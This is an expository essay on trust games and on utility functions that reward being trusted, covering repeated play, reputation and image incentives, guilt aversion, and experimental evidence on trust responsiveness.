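# Valuing being trusted: trust and reputation terms in utility functions, and cooperation in repeated games

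## What it means to value being trusted

Economists and game theorists usually define trust as making oneself vulnerable to another's choice in the expectation that the other will not exploit it. Most research on trust focuses on the person deciding whether to trust, but the person being trusted has preferences too. She may want trust for what it brings, such as customers, credit or a second chance after a mistake. She may also like being trusted for its own sake, and give something up for it even when it will bring her nothing else. The two motives often produce the same behavior, which makes them hard for an observer to tell apart. They lead to different behavior when trust stops being useful, or when someone can win it without deserving it.

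### The trust game

The standard model has two players who make one choice each. The first player decides whether to trust the second. If she does not, the game ends. If she does, the second player decides whether to honour her trust or betray it.

| | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, honoured | 3 | 3 |
| Trust, betrayed | 0 | 5 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. Suppose the second player cares only about his own payoff, will never meet the first player again, and knows that nobody else will learn what he does. If she trusts him, he will choose a payoff of 5 over 3. She can predict this before she moves, and since trusting would leave her with 0 and refusing with 1, she refuses. The resulting pair of plans is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could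 gain by changing plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

Both players finish with 1 when each could have had 3, so the second player's selfishness hurts him as much as it hurts her. He never gets to take the 5, because she expects him to take it and so doesn't trust him. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* gives an example in euros. The first player can hand over 3, which are doubled to 6, and if the second can bind himself to send back 4, both come out ahead. In the original game, the first player can do better by trusting even if she isn't certain he will honour her trust. If she thinks he will do so with probability p, trusting is worth 3p to her on average, which is more than the 1 she gets otherwise whenever p is above one third.

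The version with two yes-or-no choices goes back to the economist David Kreps. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) explain in *Trust Games and Beyond* that for this to be a game about trust, the first player must prefer honoured trust to no trust, and no trust to betrayed trust. The second player must prefer betraying trust to honouring it, and honouring it to not being trusted. The payoffs above fit this ordering (3 > 1 > 0 for her, 5 > 3 > 1 for him). Betrayal also lowers the players' combined payoff from 6 to 5.

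Most experimenters use a richer version that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. An investor sends any part of her money to a trustee, the amount triples, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. Experimenters treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) applies the same interpretation to a variant in which the trustee decides first and the investor cannot see what he chose, so the order of moves may matter less than her not knowing his choice. Real players do not behave as backward induction predicts. A meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, cited in *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018), found that on average investors send something and trustees return something.

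### Two other games, utility and discounting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

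The prisoner's dilemma uses the same numbers as the trust game, but both players are tempted to defect, not just the second. In the trust game, a first player who is convinced that the second will honour her trust will trust him, because 3 beats 1, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma still prefers to defect even when convinced that the other will cooperate. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, rightly writes that reaching the cooperative outcome requires trusting one's partner, but for a self-interested player trust is not enough. The games also turn out differently in simulated populations whose members copy those who earn more. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can protect themselves by clustering together on a network. But Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, found that trust died out on lattices and random networks, as well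 as in well-mixed populations. It survived only on networks where a few members have very many links, and then only when agents chose whom to copy by total earnings, without adjusting for the number of links.

In the donation game, which is simpler still, a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, say c = 1 and b = 3. If two people each decide whether to donate to the other, they get 2 each when both give and nothing when neither does, while a lone giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which withholding always saves exactly c, whatever the other person does. The payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 don't fit this form, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Because a donation goes one way, the game also suits situations in which a person who helps someone is later helped by somebody else.

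A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a function exists for any consistent set of preferences. Kuipers points out that this function need not be the one written into the statement of the problem. The figures in the games above are payoffs, which one can think of as money. A self-interested player's utility equals his own payoff. Someone who also cares about fairness, or about being trusted, faces the same payoffs but assigns different utilities to the outcomes, which makes it a different game.

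Players who meet more than once have to weigh later payoffs against present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to payoffs in the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and 3 in the round after that is worth 2.43. A payoff of 3 in every round, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 3/(1 − δ), or 30. A low δ can stand for impatience or for a real chance that the relationship will end before the next round.

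### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

The philosopher Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, treats trust as an attitude of the person who relies on another, and trustworthiness as a property of the person relied on. Here trustworthiness means the disposition to honour trust when betraying it would be beneficial. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because the customer will be back tomorrow may be perfectly reliable, but this does not show that she is trustworthy in this sense, because she has not yet faced a case in which cheating would benefit her.

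Philosophers disagree about whether that makes her any less trustworthy. Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people act from an interest in keeping the relationship going. McLeod objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in maintaining the relationship, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Annette Baier required goodwill instead. The definition used here is less demanding about motive. A person qualifies whether she honours trust out of goodwill, duty or a liking for being trusted, as long as she would do so even when it lowered her own payoff.

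If the trust game has two types of second player, as in *Can Centralized Sanctioning Promote Trust in Social Dilemmas?*, an untrustworthy player may be trusted and a trustworthy one refused. Good types get more satisfaction from honouring trust than from abusing it, while bad types prefer to abuse it in a single meeting. The first player cannot see which type she faces, so she trusts only if the chance of meeting a good type is better than one in three. If half of all second players are good, she trusts, and a bad type who meets her collects 5. If only one in five is good, she refuses, and a good type who would have honoured her trust gets 1.

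The second mistake is harder to notice, because the person who withholds trust never sees what would have happened. Outside the model, people base such estimates on poor evidence. *Who Deserves My Trust?* collects studies in which a partner's gender, ethnicity or facial features affected how trustworthy the partner seemed, and McLeod discusses stereotypes that portray whole groups as untrustworthy. Trustworthiness can also persist for a long time without being tested. In one simulation by Kumar and colleagues, where the investor stakes everything and a trustworthy partner returns half, trust disappeared after about 40 rounds of copying. About 15 per cent of agents were still trustworthy, probably because agents lose nothing by being trustworthy when nobody trusts them.

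Reputation is what others believe or record about an agent's past conduct or type. It is evidence of trustworthiness, but it can mislead. In the model in *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, each seller has a good or bad label that changes with the seller's conduct. Buyers almost never meet the same seller twice, so they rely on the label instead of their own past experience with the seller. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* describes how, as people learn about a particular partner, the general trust they would extend to any stranger gives way to trust based on what they know of that partner.

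Trust depends on the stakes as well as on reputation, so a good reputation is not the same as trust. Suppose a second player's record suggests an even chance that he will honour trust. In the game above, that is enough for the first player to trust him. If the payoff for staying out rises from 1 to 2, she needs a probability above two thirds, so she refuses him even though his record is the same.

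### Trust as a means and as an end

The second player in the trust game has a reason to want trust whether he plans to honour it or betray it. He gains 2 if he honours it and 4 if he betrays it, so a player who plans to betray has the stronger reason. An observer therefore learns very little from an agent's eagerness to be trusted, and has to ask what the agent wants the trust for.

An agent values being trusted as a means when it will give up no more for trust than it expects to gain from it. To a player who intends to honour it and has δ = 0.9, trust in the next round is worth 1.8 now (the extra 2, discounted once). This motive may keep a wholly selfish player honest while enough rounds remain, but it disappears when there are no further dealings. An agent that values being trusted as an end would still give something up at that point. For instance, a borrower might repay her last debt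 to a lender who is about to retire so that he goes on thinking well of her.

Whether trust deserves to be valued in this second way is a separate question. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, calls trust an "agency multiplier" because people get far more done by relying on others than alone. But he thinks an egoist who relies on other people's word because it works better for her than threats or deceit still misses something, since trusting a person also shows respect for her as a person. His argument starts from the person who trusts, but it suggests that the person trusted might care about being trusted because she receives that respect. McLeod is more cautious, noting that philosophers have said comparatively little about trust being worthwhile in itself, and that if the trust is unjustified, the respect is presumably misplaced and the value lost. On that view, a swindler's enjoyment of his victims'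 trust lacks this value. A utility function can omit this qualification and count his enjoyment in full.

The distinction between wanting trust as a means and wanting it as an end is not always clear. Philip Pettit, whose argument McLeod reports, holds that trusting people signals esteem for them, and that people honour trust because they want to keep that esteem. Someone who wants trust as a means to esteem, and not for money or gains in future rounds, would look to an observer much like someone who wants trust for itself.

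### Writing the preference down

A simple way to represent an agent that values being trusted as an end is to add a term to its utility:

U = own payoff + λ × (a measure of being trusted)

The added part is the trust term, and its weight λ sets how much payoff the agent would give up for more trust. If the measure of trust runs from 0 to 1 and λ = 2, the agent would give up as much as 2 units of payoff to go from no trust to full trust. With λ = 0, the formula describes the self-interested player again, who may still value trust as a means to higher payoffs later. An agent with a positive λ can value trust both as a means and for its own sake.

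The effect then depends on what the measure counts, and one option is the agent's own conduct. Kuipers adds 1 to a player's utility for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and subtracts 1 for defecting, to reflect demonstrated trustworthiness. His payoffs are years in jail, and testifying against one's partner saves exactly one year whatever the partner does, so the difference of 2 makes silence the better choice. He anticipates the objection that this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and replies that this is the point, because if maximising utility leads to an outcome obviously worse than the alternatives, the model has probably left something out. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* uses a related construction, which joins the trust game to a second "conscience game" and lets an agent's type represent how prosocial it is. For some beliefs the receiver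 might hold, both players send money in equilibrium. However, a measure of conduct does not require anybody to trust the agent. A player earns Kuipers's bonus even for cooperating with a partner who distrusts him, so the bonus is closer to valuing being trustworthy than to valuing being trusted.

Another option is to measure the other person's act of trusting, scoring it 1 when the first player trusts and 0 when she does not. Anyone can observe this act. But the second player already has the reward when he chooses between 3 and 5, and the act may not express trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by James Cox in which investors sent $5.97 on average in an ordinary trust game and $3.63 when the recipient could not return anything. Much of what looks like trust in these games is probably generosity, and an agent rewarded for the act would be rewarded for that too.

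The remaining candidate is what other people believe, for example the probability they assign to the agent honouring their trust. This seems closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say they want to be trusted. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse the privilege, hoping that the loan will make him more responsible. By the previous measure, they trust him. But as Pamela Hieronymi observes of people in his position, he could fairly complain that his parents do not trust him fully.

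Beliefs are harder to observe than acts, and the formula has to specify whose beliefs count and when. If the trust term depends on what the first player believes after the game, a betrayal she never detects doesn't reduce it for the second player. He can keep the 5 and tell her the money went missing in the post, and if she believes him, she will trust him as much as before.

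## How a reward for being trusted changes an agent's choices

A trust term changes an agent's decision only if it adds more to one option than to another. In the trust game, the second player gets 5 for betraying the first player's trust and 3 for honouring it, so he will honour it only if the term is worth at least 2 more to him when he does than when he betrays. Whether the term can make that much difference depends on what it rewards, which could be his own conduct, each round in which the first player trusts him, or what observers believe about him. The thresholds derived below are specific to the payoffs in this running example.

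### Rewarding trustworthy conduct

Suppose the second player gets an extra λ whenever he honours trust. Honouring is then worth 3 + λ to him and betrayal is still worth 5, so he honours if λ is at least 2 (assuming he honours when indifferent, at exactly 2). He does so even if he will never meet the first player again and nobody else is watching. But a large enough gain from betrayal can outweigh λ, just as a bookkeeper who would never steal from the petty cash might still be tempted by the payroll. With λ = 2.5, he honours trust at these stakes. If every payoff doubles and λ stays the same, betrayal brings him 4 more than honouring before λ is counted, so he betrays.

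The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used a term of this kind to explain why people cooperate more than self-interest predicts. In the approach she describes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), trustworthy players add something to the payoff from honoring another player's trust, while a "rational egoist" adds nothing.

She also reports an experiment that gives some idea of how many people have a λ large enough to matter. In it, 136 people played a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and one after the other. After choosing, but before learning what their partner had done, they ranked the possible outcomes. Forty per cent ranked mutual cooperation above defecting on a cooperator, although defecting paid them substantially more, and another 27 per cent were indifferent. If a conduct reward explains these rankings, it exceeded the temptation for the first group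 and roughly equalled it for the second. However, people gave up no money by stating a ranking, they may have ranked the outcomes to justify the choice they had just made, and a dislike of unequal payoffs would produce the same answers.

The preference also seems to depend on experience. Ostrom describes another group of 72 people who had just played 12 rounds with randomly changing partners, mostly with little cooperation. Only 19 per cent preferred mutual cooperation, and 17 per cent were indifferent. A fixed λ is therefore a simplification, at least for people who repeatedly meet uncooperative partners.

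### Kuipers's change to the prisoner's dilemma

Kuipers, in *AI and Society*, also applies his bonus for trustworthiness to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. This time he adds a reward for cooperating and a penalty for defecting without fixing their size. If the reward is r and the penalty is p, a player's utilities become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
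| Cooperate | 3 + r | r |
| Defect | 5 − p | 1 − p |

Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is better if 3 + r > 5 − p, which means r + p > 2. Against a partner who defects, cooperating is better if r > 1 − p, which means r + p > 1. So r + p must exceed 2 for cooperation to be better whatever the partner does. If r + p is below 1, defection is still better in both cases.

When r + p is between 1 and 2, each player's best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. At 1.5, for example, a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, because the extra 2 outweighs the 1.5, but does better by cooperating with a defector. This game, known as Chicken, has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other exploits him, even though both moderately value trustworthiness. In a third equilibrium, each cooperates with probability r + p − 1. At r + p = 1.5 that probability is one half,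 so both cooperate at once only a quarter of the time.

A bonus and penalty of 1 were enough in the jail-term version in *Trust and Cooperation*, but with these payoffs, a player who is sure that his partner will cooperate gets 4 whether he cooperates or defects. Kuipers admits that his remedy is "not robust to the choice of reward and penalty values".

He still prefers it to the usual explanation, which is that players cooperate because they will meet again. He calls that approach's results fragile and says they rest on implausible assumptions about what players can remember and infer. *Trust and Cooperation* adds that the predictions differ between finite and infinite sequences of games, and that the analysis is tractable only if the players repeat the same game. These complaints are fair, since most real relationships do not consist of one game played repeatedly.

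But his own proposal has a similar weakness. It needs a reason why r + p is greater than 2, and a modeller who picks the values after seeing people cooperate hasn't explained why they cooperate. To make predictions, the model needs a separate estimate of how much people care about being trustworthy. Ostrom's rankings are a rough starting point for that estimate.

Kuipers also responds to critics who think a utility function should count only objective things, such as money or years in jail, and leave out character. He argues that a good poker player has to judge how willing an opponent is to bluff. That is true, but a player can do this while caring only about money. The example is a good argument for including a player's beliefs about his opponent's character in the model, but a much weaker one for rewarding him for his own character.

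### Rewarding each round of trust

Now suppose the second player gets a reward of λ in every round in which the first player trusts him, whatever he does next. If they meet only once, he already has the reward when he chooses, so he compares 3 + λ with 5 + λ and betrays, however large λ is. The first player expects this and doesn't trust him.

The reward does affect what he would do before she decides. If he could pay to bind himself to honour her trust, he would pay up to 2 + λ, because he would get 3 + λ with her trust and 1 without it. With λ = 4, he would pay as much as 6. His payoff would then be 3 − 6 = −3, compared with 1 if she had refused him, and the satisfaction of being trusted, worth 4, would make up the difference.

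When the two players meet repeatedly, he has to consider the rounds of trust he would lose. Suppose the first player trusts him until he betrays her and never trusts him again afterwards. Betrayal gains him 2 now. In each later round he gets 1 instead of 3 + λ, a loss of 2 + λ. With discount factor δ, a loss of 2 + λ in every round from the next one onwards is worth δ(2 + λ)/(1 − δ) today. He honours her trust if

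δ(2 + λ)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives δ(2 + λ) ≥ 2 − 2δ, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ 2/(4 + λ).

Without a trust term, he is purely self-interested and needs a discount factor of at least one half to honour her trust. A positive λ lowers this requirement, because he then loses more than money when she stops trusting him. It also lets her be more forgiving. If she refuses him for one round after a betrayal and then trusts him again, he loses only δ(2 + λ), so honouring requires δ ≥ 2/(2 + λ).

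| λ | Loss in each round without trust | Lowest δ if she never trusts him again | Lowest δ if she refuses for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | None below 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If δ is the chance of another round, a second player with λ = 0 will honour the first player's trust only if he expects at least one more round on average. With λ = 4, an average of a third of a round is enough. The last column matters because people make mistakes, and a first player who never forgives will eventually end a good relationship over one. A single round of refusal can deter a second player who minds losing her trust, but not one who cares only about his own payoff.

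Even a very large λ doesn't help if both players know which round is the last. He would betray her in that round, so she refuses to trust him. His conduct in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect whether she trusts him later, so he would betray her there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But a conduct reward of 2 keeps him honest in every round, including the last. Both calculations assume that she notices every betrayal. If she might miss one, a player who values being trusted has an extra reason to hide it.

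### Rewarding what observers believe

The borrower who repays her retiring lender wants his good opinion, not further rounds of trust. In the trust game, suppose the second player's reward is λ times the probability that observers assign to his being trustworthy. They learn what he did with probability x. If they learn that he honoured trust, they think him trustworthy with probability H, and if they learn that he betrayed it, with probability B. If they learn nothing, their opinion stays where it was, so that case adds the same amount to both options. He honours trust when

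λ × x × (H − B) ≥ 2.

With λ = 5, an even chance of being seen, and a gap in belief of 0.8, the left side is exactly 2, which is just enough for him to honour the trust. No λ is large enough if observers never learn what he did, or would think the same of him either way. Since the gap cannot be greater than 1, a player with λ below 2 betrays even when he is certain to be seen.

Ostrom makes a related distinction between two costs of breaking a norm. She calls the cost guilt when it is entirely self-inflicted and shame when other people know about the failure. A player who would feel guilt has something like a conduct reward, while shame requires an audience. (Economists also study a narrower motive called guilt aversion, in which the cost depends on how much the other person expected.)

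Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built the best-known economic model of this motive. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, consider people who decide how much to contribute to some good cause. A person who contributes an amount a bears a cost C(a) and may receive a payment y for each unit. In their notation, the person maximises

(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + x × [γ_a × E(v_a) − γ_y × E(v_y)].

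Here v_a is how much the person values contributing in itself, and v_y is how much they value money. Both vary from person to person, and nobody else can see them. E(v_a) and E(v_y) are observers' best estimates of these values after seeing the contribution and the payment. The weights γ_a and γ_y measure how much the person wants to look public-spirited and how much they want to avoid looking greedy, and x is how visible the act is. The first part of the formula contains a conduct reward (v_a), and the last part is a reward for what others believe.

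Being public-spirited is a broader trait than being trustworthy, but the model fits honouring trust reasonably well because the act in it can be a response to somebody else's cooperation. The model doesn't depend on why people want a good reputation, which may bring them better partners or feel good. The observer can also be read as the person's own later self. People remember what they did more easily than why they did it, so they may judge their own character by their past actions. On this reading, x is the chance that they forget their motives, and a reward for belief can keep someone honest even when nobody else is watching.

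An example that Bénabou and Tirole take from Patricia Funk suggests that an outside audience can have a large effect. When Switzerland introduced voting by mail, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. Voting became easier and less visible at the same time, so we can't tell from this example how large either effect was. But making voting easier should, on its own, have raised turnout.

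### Why payment can weaken the motive

Paying people for good conduct changes what observers can infer from it. Without payment, the people who contribute are those who care enough about contributing. Payment also attracts people who want the money, so observers attribute a contribution partly to that motive and less to caring about contributing.

Bénabou and Tirole work this out for the case in which both values follow a normal distribution and everyone has the same concern for their image. If the two values are unrelated, the weight that observers put on a contribution as evidence of public spirit is

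1/(1 + y² × s²),

where s is the spread of people's valuations of money divided by the spread of their valuations of contributing. If the two spreads are equal, the weight is 1 with no payment, one half with y = 1 and one fifth with y = 2. Contributing then does less for a person's image, and a concern about looking greedy makes matters worse. The payment still attracts people in the ordinary way, so total contributions may rise or fall. They fall over some range of payments if people care enough about their image.

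Suppose a marketplace pays the second player in the trust game a bonus of 1 for honouring trust. Before the bonus, λ = 4, everyone sees what he does, and the gap in belief is 0.6, so his image reward is 2.4. This is more than the 2 he would gain by betraying, so he honours trust. If the bonus shrinks the gap to 0.2, his image reward falls to 0.8. He then gets 1.8 for honouring trust, including the bonus, which is less than 2, so he betrays. The bonus can cause betrayal only if it reduces his image reward by more than 1, and even then he may still honour trust. With a gap of 0.3, for example, he would get 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 for honouring trust and would keep doing so.

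An experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, which Bénabou and Tirole cite as a close match to their prediction, asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme:

| | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| Payment of about $7 | 30% | 37% |
| Payment they could give to charity | 53% | 33% |

The payment sharply reduced the women's willingness, while the rise in the men's was not statistically significant. Letting people pass the money to a cancer charity fully restored the women's willingness. Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference by assuming that women care more about appearing compassionate, to others or to themselves. Greater generosity among women would explain the first row but not the second. However, the experiment did not measure concern for image, and its 238 participants were spread over six groups, so each percentage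 is based on only about 40 answers.

Bénabou and Tirole show that people may accept a payment that spoils the signal, even when everybody would see them refuse it. Observers may take a refusal as a sign that the person is anxious to look good, which, like wanting the money, is a less flattering motive than public spirit.

Publicity has the same problem. If people differ in how much they care about their image and observers can't tell who cares most, then the more public an act is, the more likely it is that someone did it for show. In the normal-distribution version of the model, if people's concern about looking greedy is known, the average image incentive grows only with the cube root of visibility once visibility is high. Eight times as much publicity then only doubles the incentive. Prizes, plaques and public ratings can make people behave better, but each increase in publicity has less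 effect than the one before.

### Why the motive depends on what others do

Observers judge an act by who else does it, so the difference between what they believe about an agent who honours trust and one who betrays it depends on the rest of the population. Two small examples, which use the trust game's payoffs and assume that observers see every choice, show that this dependence can work in opposite directions.

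Suppose half of the second players in a population are commitment types, who honour trust whatever the payoffs. The others gain 2 by betraying trust, but they also want to be seen as commitment types. Their image reward is λ = 3 times the probability that observers assign to their being one. If none of these other players honoured trust, honouring would prove that a player was a commitment type and bring the full reward of 3, so some of them would start to honour. As more of them do, honouring becomes weaker evidence of commitment and the reward falls. If all of them honoured, observers would put the probability at one half and the reward would be only 1.5, so some would go back to betraying. The population settles where half of these other players honour. A player who honours is then a commitment type with probability 2/3, so the image reward is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gain from betraying.

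In the other population, 20 per cent of second players always betray. The rest have λ = 4 and want people to think that they are not among the 20 per cent. If all the rest honour trust, observers know that anyone who betrays is one of the 20 per cent. A player who betrayed would lose an image reward of 4, so the rest keep honouring trust. If all the rest betray, there is only a 20 per cent chance that a betrayer is one of those who always betray. Honouring trust would raise observers' opinion of him from 0.8 to 1. With λ = 4, that increase of 0.2 is worth 0.8 to him, which is too little to stop him betraying. Both patterns can therefore persist with the same people and the same λ.

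Bénabou and Tirole describe this as the difference between honour and stigma. When few people have very low standards, most people are anxious not to look like them, and the stigma of behaving badly grows as good behaviour spreads. Different places can then end up with quite different norms. When only a few people have exceptionally high standards, others want the honour of resembling them, and that honour fades as more people earn it. Between these two cases, if intrinsic values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average contributor's value is one half higher than the average non-contributor's, however many people contribute.

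Stigma is also weaker when honest people often fail to repay through bad luck, because observers can't conclude much from a missed payment. This makes it less likely that several different norms are possible. If circumstances often force people to repay, repayment earns them little credit, but failing to repay is still damning. Bénabou and Tirole expect crime to be a case of stigma and heroic acts to be a case of distinction. They conclude that legal penalties for crime become more effective because social pressure increases with them, whereas rewards for heroism partly replace the esteem people would have earned anyway.

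The same reasoning limits how much people as a group can gain from caring about reputation. If observers reason correctly, their average estimate of people's character equals the true average, whatever anyone does, so one person's image can improve only if other people's images worsen. In the trust game, an image reward can benefit both players by inducing honest conduct, which gives them 3 each instead of 1, but it cannot raise the average image of second players. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that the best subsidy for good conduct is smaller than the conduct's benefit to others would suggest, because people already do some of it to win esteem from one another.

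### When the first player does not know λ

So far the first player has known the second player's preferences. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) study players who differ in their preferences and in what they know about each other's preferences. The simplest case is a conduct reward in a single meeting. If the first player knows λ, she trusts when it is at least 2, refuses otherwise, and never makes a mistake.

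If she knows only how common such players are, she has to treat all second players alike, and she trusts them only if more than a third are of this kind. Suppose a quarter are. She then refuses everyone.

An imperfect signal can change this. Suppose she forms an impression of each second player, which is correct with probability s whether he is trustworthy or not. After a good impression, the chance that he is trustworthy is 0.25s/(0.25s + 0.75(1 − s)). This is above one third when s is above 0.6, so she can then begin to trust those who make a good impression.

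Ostrom lists seeing one another, talking face to face and monitoring as sources of such signals. She cites an experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan in which people who had talked to each other predicted significantly better than chance who would cooperate. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the stakes and on how many people are trustworthy. Strangers who trade online get fewer of these signals. Güth and Kliemt (2004) argue that eBay relied more on community feeling and intrinsic motivation than on incentives such as reputation scores. If so, eBay's buyers depended on sellers having a large enough λ, which the buyers could not observe directly.

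If the second player is rewarded for each round in which he is trusted, knowing λ doesn't help the first player in a single meeting, because he will betray her whatever its value. In repeated play, she needs to know both λ and his discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.4 and she never forgives a betrayal, a player with λ = 1 has barely enough reason to honour her trust, and a player with λ = 0 will betray it. If she thinks λ is 0 when it is 1, she will refuse to trust someone who would have been honest.

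A reward for belief is harder to judge, because she must also know who will hear about his conduct and what they will conclude from it. Suppose he has honoured trust many times, always in public, and she is now considering a private deal with him that nobody else will ever hear about. If he honoured trust because of a conduct reward of 2 or more, he will honour hers too. If he did it for his image, he will take the 5, so she can't predict his choice from his public record alone.

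## Evidence that people act differently when they are trusted

Many people seem to be more trustworthy towards someone who trusts them than towards someone who expects them to cheat. A tenant, for example, may feel worse about leaving a flat dirty if the landlord never asked for a deposit than if he photographed every scratch on the day she moved in. A fixed conduct reward can't explain this difference, because it is the same whether or not the other person trusts her. Philosophers and economists have two main explanations, trust responsiveness and guilt aversion, and economists have tested both in the laboratory.

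### Trust responsiveness and guilt aversion

A trust-responsive person honours trust because she believes the other person is confident that she will. Pelligra (2006), in *Trust Responsiveness*, contrasts this motive with altruism and a dislike of inequality, both of which people have before anybody trusts them. On his account, being trusted creates part of the motive for honouring the trust. He takes an early version of the idea from H. J. N. Horsburgh's 1960 description of "therapeutic trust", relying on someone partly to make him more reliable. In *Les Misérables*, for example, Jean Valjean steals a bishop's silver, and when the police bring him back, the bishop vouches for him and lets him keep it. Valjean spends the rest of his life trying to be honest.

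Philip Pettit thinks people honour trust to keep the esteem it signals, and he considers this motive slightly shameful. Pelligra replies that the motive ranges from vanity to a sincere wish to deserve praise, a distinction he finds in David Hume and Adam Smith. The distinction affects behaviour, because a vain person has no reason to honour trust if nobody will find out, while a person who wants to deserve praise still has one.

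Guilt aversion depends on the other person's expectations about what she will get. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg proposed the standard formula in 2007, and Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016), in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, apply it to a game very similar to the one used here. A guilt-averse player's utility is

own payoff − θ × max(0, what the other player expected − what she got).

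The weight θ is the player's sensitivity to guilt. The "max" means that he feels guilty for giving her less than she expected but gets no bonus for giving her more.

In the trust game, suppose the second player believes that the first player puts the chance of his honouring her trust at τ. She then expects 3τ from trusting him, since she gets 3 if he honours her trust and 0 if he doesn't. If he betrays her, she falls short of her expectation by the full 3τ, so betrayal is worth 5 − 3θτ to him. Honouring her trust gives her at least what she expected, so it is worth 3. He honours if 3 ≥ 5 − 3θτ, which means

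θτ ≥ 2/3.

With θ = 1, he honours her trust if he thinks she sees more than a two-thirds chance that he will. At τ = 0.9, betrayal is worth 2.3 to him, less than the 3 he gets from honouring her trust. At τ = 0.5, betrayal is worth 3.5, so he betrays her.

Guilt, unlike a fixed conduct reward, grows with the stakes. If every payoff doubles, he gains 4 by betraying her, but she also expects twice as much, so the condition is still θτ ≥ 2/3.

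### Why trust can be partly self-fulfilling

Two outcomes are possible when θ = 1 and both players know it. If the first player is sure that the second will honour her trust, and he knows this, betrayal is worth only 2 to him, so he honours her trust and her confidence proves correct. If she is sure that he will betray her, she refuses to trust him and sees no evidence that she might have been wrong.

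If the first player cares only about money, the second player can also infer from being trusted that τ is at least one third, because she wouldn't trust him otherwise. Knowing this is enough to make him honour her trust if θ is 2 or more. But if θ is below two thirds, he betrays her even if she is certain that he won't. Her confidence therefore makes the most difference to people whose θ is between these values.

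This may help explain why paying or monitoring people sometimes makes them behave worse. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation was that payment makes good conduct less impressive to observers. *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) suggests another, that an employer who offers a financial incentive reveals that she doesn't expect good conduct without it. In the running game with θ = 1, anything that lowers τ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the second player betray the first, unless it also makes betrayal less profitable.

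The same reasoning gives the first player a motive to exaggerate her confidence in the second player, so he has a reason to discount what she tells him. An experimenter who wants to know whether confidence affects behavior has to get around this problem.

### An experiment on confidence

Bacharach and colleagues got around this problem by telling second players how confident other first players were in their partners. They ran ten sessions at Oxford in 2001, each with four first players and four second players. Before each game, every first player stated how likely she thought her partner was to honour her trust. Each second player then saw the average statement of the three first players he was not paired with, and guessed what his own partner had said. Participants earned money for accurate statements and guesses. A first player's current partner never saw her statement, so she had little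 to gain by exaggerating it.

Both players then chose at the same time, so the second player had to decide what he would do if the first player trusted him, without knowing whether she had done so. In every version of the game, each player got £3 if she trusted him and he honoured her trust. If he betrayed her, she lost £3 and he got £4.50. The versions differed only in what happened if she withheld her trust.

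| | Gratuitous | Kind | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs without trust (first, second) | £0, £3 | £0, £0 | −£1.50, £0 |
| First players who trusted | 33% | 52% | 61% |
| Second players who chose to honour trust | 27% | 40% | 52% |
| Estimated share honouring if they think she gives it no chance | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Estimated share honouring if they think she is certain of it | 21% | 70% | 92% |

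In the gratuitous game, an honest second player gets £3 whether or not the first player trusts him, so her trust does him no favour. In the kind game, her trust does him a favour, and in the needy game she also has a loss to avoid. The estimates suggest that second players respond strongly to the first player's confidence in them, but only when trusting them is kind or the first player needs to trust them. Neither kindness nor need made any difference when second players thought the first player expected nothing from them.

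The lack of an effect of confidence in the gratuitous game is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers started with a statistical model that included many other characteristics of the participants, then removed variables that were not significant. In the fuller model, confidence had a significant effect in all three games. The finding that confidence matters in the other two games is more secure.

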